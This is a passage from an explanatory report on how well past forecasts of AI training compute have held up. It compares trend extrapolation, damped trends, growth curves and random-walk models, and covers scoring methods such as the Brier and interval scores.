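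Sarma and colleagues go further and advise planners not to debate precise probabilities at all, but to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly covered by existing plans, as defence ministries do for contingencies they consider unlikely. This is good advice when preparing for one future does not interfere with preparing for another. It is less useful to a regulator who must choose a single threshold, or to a company that must decide this year whether to order a power plant, because those decisions favour some futures over others even if no one assigns explicit weights.

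Defenders of weighting reply that a straight-line forecast is also weighted, with 100% on one path and zero on the rest. Explicit weights at least let readers see where they disagree. A reader who thinks the slowest path deserves 40% instead of 20% can quickly redo the calculation, but can't do so if the forecast is only that growth will "probably slow at some point".

Weights can also be scored, commonly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An 80% forecast that the crossing comes before 2030 scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.

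This second reply is weaker than it sounds, because one outcome is little evidence of whether a forecaster's probability was right. If the true chance of each event is 80%, it takes about 33 independent forecasts before the results typically favour a forecaster who says 80% over one who says 60% by odds of 20 to 1. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts about AI compute are also far from independent, since one investment slump would make many of them wrong at once.

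Scoring works better on questions that resolve sooner. A forecaster with the three paths above can publish probabilities for the size of the largest training run at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, chip sales in each quarter, and the length of the longest run. The weights on the paths imply some of these probabilities, and the outcomes will be known years before anyone knows when growth slowed.

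## Which methods have forecast best where the outcome is known?

Several forecasts of training compute are now old enough to check. The best-known ones started from the trend OpenAI published in 2018 but differed on how long it would continue.

### OpenAI's trend and Carey's limit

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published in May 2018, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years" because start-ups were designing AI chips, new methods let researchers use more chips in parallel, and the largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars.

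It also described absolute limits as far away, because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But if spending started at $5 million and grew as fast as compute had, it would reach $1 trillion in five years, so the limits were fairly close.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a US House committee in 2018 that the company expected the trend in AI compute to continue for five years on proven hardware. Doubling every 3.4 months for five years would multiply compute by about 200,000. But GPT-4, the largest known model in mid-2023, used roughly 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest model in OpenAI's data.

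In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) had called Brockman's prediction bold because he had calculated when the trend would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. Carey assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment and the US government at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Companies would reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Specialised chips might add 3 or 4 years, so the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

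The formula for rising costs in Carey's footnotes mistakenly uses the number of years per tenfold increase as the number of tenfold increases per year. With that corrected, companies reach their limit after 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government after 4.5 to 5.5, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The trend ended within Carey's limit, but not because of cost. Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) counted less than one doubling in the compute used by the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. Growth had stalled at about the time OpenAI published its analysis, when the largest runs still cost millions. Even GPT-4, released around the end of Carey's window for companies, cost about $100 million, a two-hundredth of the supposed limit. Carey had said that his figures were upper bounds and that the trend might stop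 sooner, so his forecast was correct. But it was a weak claim, because any earlier end would have confirmed it.

### Lohn and Musser's cost argument

In *AI and Compute* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University), Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated the cost of staying on the same trend line at Google's rates for renting chips. A model on the trend at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. By October 2024 the next record-setting model would have cost more than a year of the Apollo programme at its peak share of GDP, and by June 2026 more than the entire US GDP. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already.

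CSET's *AI and Compute* estimates how long cheaper computation would delay the date when training costs reach GDP. If performance per dollar doubled every four years, that date would come five months later, in November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027. The supply of chips gives an even earlier limit. The report estimates that by December 2025 a model on the trend would have needed every accelerator in every data centre for three years. Even if supply were ten times the estimate, that limit would come only a year later.

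These checks made the argument look stronger than it was because they did not vary the growth rate. If compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-3's actual level, at constant prices, a training run would cost as much as the US GDP in about October 2030, more than four years later than on OpenAI's trend line. When a series grows quickly, a large error in the ceiling changes the date it is reached only slightly, but an error in the growth rate can change that date by years.

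Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month trend could not last, and they expected growth to slow rather than stop. They also estimated that a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters, which they called GPT-4, would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9×10^25 FLOP. The real GPT-4, released 14 months later, had a different design but used about half that much compute. They were less accurate in expecting progress after the slowdown to come far more from efficiency than from massive increases in compute. Compute for the largest training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025.

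Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, revisited the question with Epoch AI's data and found that a line with a slowdown fitted the largest models far better than a straight one. He also noted that the gaps between releases of OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Another doubling would have put GPT-5 in September 2028, but it was released in August 2025, less than 900 days after GPT-4.

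### Right about a slowdown, wrong about its date

The forecasts gave a date by which growth would slow, and they were right that it would slow. Epoch AI later found strong evidence that growth among the ten largest models had slowed to 4.2 times a year, even after excluding the two AlphaGo systems, which distort the trend. But it estimated that the break came in 2018, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Lohn and Musser were therefore forecasting a break that had probably happened about four years earlier, and Brockman ruled it out while it was under way.

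Later data from Sevilla and colleagues also showed slower doubling than OpenAI's original slope, because the five years OpenAI covered were unusual rather than because it had measured badly. For 2012 to 2017 alone, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, or 4.5 months without the very large models. OpenAI aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of two or three, and a threefold error at one end of a five-year record changes the slope by only about 0.1 OOM a year.

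Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could catch up quickly until they needed dedicated clusters. It is not confident in this explanation, but OpenAI's account of the period is consistent with it. Until 2014 most results used between one and eight graphics chips, and by 2016 researchers were using up to a hundred. If this explanation is right, someone who had asked how much of the growth came from catching up could have expected a slowdown in 2018. Carey, like Lohn and Musser, looked for one in budgets, which were still far from exhausted.

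### Damped trends in forecasting competitions

Forecasting competitions offer many more known outcomes than AI does. In the first M-competition, the statistician Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues compared methods on 1,001 business, economic and demographic time series. They withheld the end of each series, forecast it from the rest and measured the errors.

*Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) used this collection to compare a linear trend with one that could fade. Their program set the damping, which controls how quickly the trend fades, from each series' past values. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the actual value.

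| Steps ahead | Linear trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% |
| All horizons | 18.1% | 16.2% |

Damping helped more at longer horizons, where straight lines tended to overshoot. The median error fell much less than the average, from 8.8% to 8.4%, so most of the benefit came from avoiding a few very bad forecasts. How a program estimated the initial trend could matter even more. An earlier version of the same linear method, with different starting values, had an average error of 22.9%.

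The evidence is weaker for a series like training compute. The competition withheld only six observations from yearly series, so the results for 12 and 18 steps come from monthly data and reach only 12 and 18 months ahead. A smaller sample of 111 series included 20 yearly ones, most with a strong trend. The program damped only about a fifth of them, and the two methods were about equally accurate. When the trend was strong, forecasts from a commercial system that damped every series fell well below the data.

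In M3, a larger competition with 3,003 series, the damped trend had an average error of 13.6% on a slightly different percentage measure. Gardner and McKenzie, in *Why the damped trend works*, found that their program chose some damping in 70 to 84% of the series, depending on the starting values, and in 57 to 71% of the yearly series. These percentages of series show how often damping fitted the past best. The paper gives no error for an undamped trend to compare with the 13.6%.

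These methods mostly damp a trend in the original units. For exponential growth, the forecaster should instead damp the growth factor or work with logarithms. Gardner (2006) wrote that the most important practical advance in two decades of research on these methods was a robust method for such damped multiplicative trends.

### Growth curves and a random walk

Comparisons of S-curves have not found one type that forecasts best in general. Young (1993), in *Technological Growth Curves*, fitted nine types of curve to many series and found that the best choice depended on the characteristics of the data. She recommended using those characteristics to choose a curve before fitting any. Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, compared curves on telecommunications data and found that simple ones, such as the logistic and the Gompertz, performed well compared with more flexible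 ones. Telecommunications is a favourable test because the number of possible subscribers roughly indicates the ceiling.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a method with no ceiling at all. They used historical costs for 53 technologies and treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Unlike scatter around a fixed line, a shock permanently moves the starting point for all later years. The forecast for τ years ahead adds τ times the estimated drift to today's value. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

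K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecaster multiplies by τ, so it is the larger of the two once the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record. Farmer and Lafond also allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year, which widens the bands.

They then made forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available at each, and compared them with what happened. After they rescaled the errors with their formula, the errors for different technologies and horizons followed nearly the same distribution. That is the best evidence in this field that a forecaster can state in advance how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be.

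The formula gives plausible bands for training compute, but it doesn't allow for a lasting change in μ, and when past growth has been steady the bands are narrow and can easily miss one. If a forecaster has six yearly changes with shocks of 0.1 OOM, the standard error is about 0.1 OOM after one year, 0.3 after five and 0.5 after ten. A 95% interval for the fifth year, allowing for the short record, is about 0.8 OOM either side. If growth slowed from 5 to 2.5 times a year just after the forecast, compute in the fifth year would be 1.5 OOM below the central estimate, far outside the interval. With shocks of 0.3 OOM, the interval would be wide enough to include the same slowdown.

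The backtests include any breaks in trend that those 53 technologies went through, so the pooled results are some guide to how often trends change. But Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies with a clear record of improvement, and no one knows whether AI compute resembles them.

### Oil, solar power and epidemics

The same method produced both a famous success and a famous failure in forecasting oil production. In 1956 M. King Hubbert forecast US production by drawing a bell-shaped curve, with the area under it equal to all the oil that could ever be recovered. He calculated that production would peak around 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. Production peaked in 1970, which matched the forecast based on the larger total.

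Hubbert took the total amount of recoverable oil from geological estimates for a country that drillers had already explored thoroughly. He could not have dated the peak from the production curve alone, because the United States had produced only a little over 50 billion barrels when he made the forecast, about a quarter of the higher total, and a ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. The date was also not very sensitive to the total, since a third more oil delayed the peak by only five years.

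Even Hubbert's successful US forecast put the peak level too low. US production also rose again after 2008, when companies learned to extract oil from shale, and passed its 1970 record in 2018. His failed world forecast assumed that the world would produce about 1,250 billion barrels in total, and it has already produced more than that. The method worked where the estimate of the total was good and technology stayed much the same for a while.

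Forecasts of solar power have made the opposite mistake, expecting growth to level off straight away. Astral Codex Ten describes a comparison of actual installations with successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The outlook showed additions of solar capacity flattening year after year, but they kept growing. The blog found the same pattern in United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing.

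The IEA describes its outlooks as scenarios that depend on stated policies, not as forecasts. That is a fair defence of any one edition, but users who treated the central scenario as a likely future were wrong in the same direction each time. These errors are also less independent than they look, and ten of them are closer to one mistake than to ten if each edition reuses the assumption that growth is about to level off.

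Early forecasts of COVID-19 deaths failed in a similar way, but within weeks instead of years. In April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, at the University of Washington, fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative deaths. It projected about 60,000 US deaths by early August, with an upper bound of about 127,000, assuming social distancing would continue. The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April and had more than 150,000 by August. Because the curve was symmetric, projected daily deaths fell as fast as they had risen, but actual daily deaths fell much more slowly.

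Castro and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, explain why better data would not have made epidemic forecasts precise. They took a standard epidemic model, added people who move in and out of confinement, and fitted it to Spanish data. While cases were still growing, a slowdown in new infections was compatible with either an imminent peak or continued growth, because confinement reverses an epidemic only above a certain threshold. Forecasts were reliable for a short time, and then the range of predictions widened very quickly. The same happened with artificial data that contained no errors, and adding more data did not necessarily help. They concluded that forecasters can give only probabilities for each outcome.

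Lists of predicted ceilings that were later passed exaggerate how often trends continue, because people remember embarrassing forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's own example of a trend that ended is the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h for decades. A fair test would choose the series first and then look at the outcomes, as the M-competitions did. The logistic fit to METR's time horizon also failed, but nobody knows how many similar fits were never published.

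### Scoring a dated forecast

A fair test scores forecasts made from data up to a fixed date, called the forecast origin. It holds out everything later, including revisions to old figures if possible. Otherwise, a curve that someone keeps refitting will always appear to have been nearly right.

Forecast errors for a series that grows exponentially should be measured in logarithms. A forecast that is ten times too high has an error of 900%, but one that is ten times too low has an error of only 90%, so scoring by percentage error favors low forecasts. Measured in orders of magnitude (OOM), both errors are the same size. Dividing the error in OOM by the actual growth rate in OOM per year gives the error in years.

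The score also needs a benchmark. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* recommends dividing a method's average error by the average error of a simple no-change forecast on the past data, which makes results comparable across series. A no-change forecast is too easy to beat when compute grows several-fold a year, so the benchmark for compute should be a plain exponential fitted to the same data. A model with a ceiling justifies its extra assumptions only if it forecasts more accurately than that exponential.

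Intervals need a separate check. A set of 95% intervals should contain the outcome about 19 times out of 20, but a forecaster can achieve that by making them uselessly wide. The interval score therefore adds a penalty for a miss to the width:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) · (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

Here l and u are the ends of the interval, and α is the chance of a miss the forecaster allows, 0.05 for a 95% interval. Lower scores are better. The April 2020 forecast of US deaths had a lower bound of about 31,000, and its interval was 0.6 OOM wide. The outcome was 0.09 OOM above the upper bound, so the score was about 4. An interval from 20,000 to 200,000 would have scored 1. By this measure, Epoch AI's 2022 compute projection would also have done better with a wider range for 2025.

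### A small test on training compute

These rules allow a rough comparison of methods on AI compute. Each row below starts from GPT-3 in May 2020, at 3.1×10^23 FLOP, and applies a growth rate measured on data from before 2022. Epoch AI calculated that before mid-2020, compute grew 6.9 times a year among frontier models and 3.2 times a year among all notable models. The damped rows reduce those rates with φ = 0.9 a year, as in the earlier example. The entries are errors in OOM, with a plus sign where the forecast was too high.

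| Assumed growth | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | +1.1 | +2.2 | +3.1 |
| 6.9 times a year | +0.5 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| 6.9 times a year, damped | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3.2 times a year | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 3.2 times a year, damped | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| One doubling in three years | −1.5 | −2.7 | −2.9 |

Extending OpenAI's trend line and extending the stall that followed it gave the two worst forecasts, which missed by similar amounts in opposite directions. Both were based on short periods. Growth rates from a decade of data gave much better forecasts, and the actual path lay between them.

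Damping made the forecast from the steeper rate excellent and the forecast from the shallower rate worse. This fits the competition results, in which damping helped mainly by correcting trends that were too steep. But the evidence isn't enough to conclude that φ = 0.9 is right for compute. The successful curve implies that compute grew only 2.7 times in the year to September 2026, while Epoch AI still puts the trend at 5 times a year. Epoch AI also calculated both long-run rates in 2024, from a database whose compilers knew which older models had proved important.

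The three columns also aren't independent tests, because each later model builds on the hardware and budgets of the earlier ones. A forecast that was too high for GPT-4 will probably be too high for Grok 4. Since fast growth began around 2010, there have been only three full five-year periods that don't overlap. Even three independent outcomes would be weak evidence of whether a forecaster's 95% intervals are accurate. Accurate ones would contain all three outcomes 86% of the time, but intervals that each had only a 60% chance of containing the outcome would still contain all three 22% of the time.

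There is even less evidence for algorithmic efficiency. The only dated forecast with a clear result is Cotra's, whose starting rate was too low. In 2022, CSET forecast that if growth in compute slowed, better algorithms would probably not fully make up for it. Its main evidence was that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. Compute has kept growing quickly since, so nobody has been able to test this forecast.
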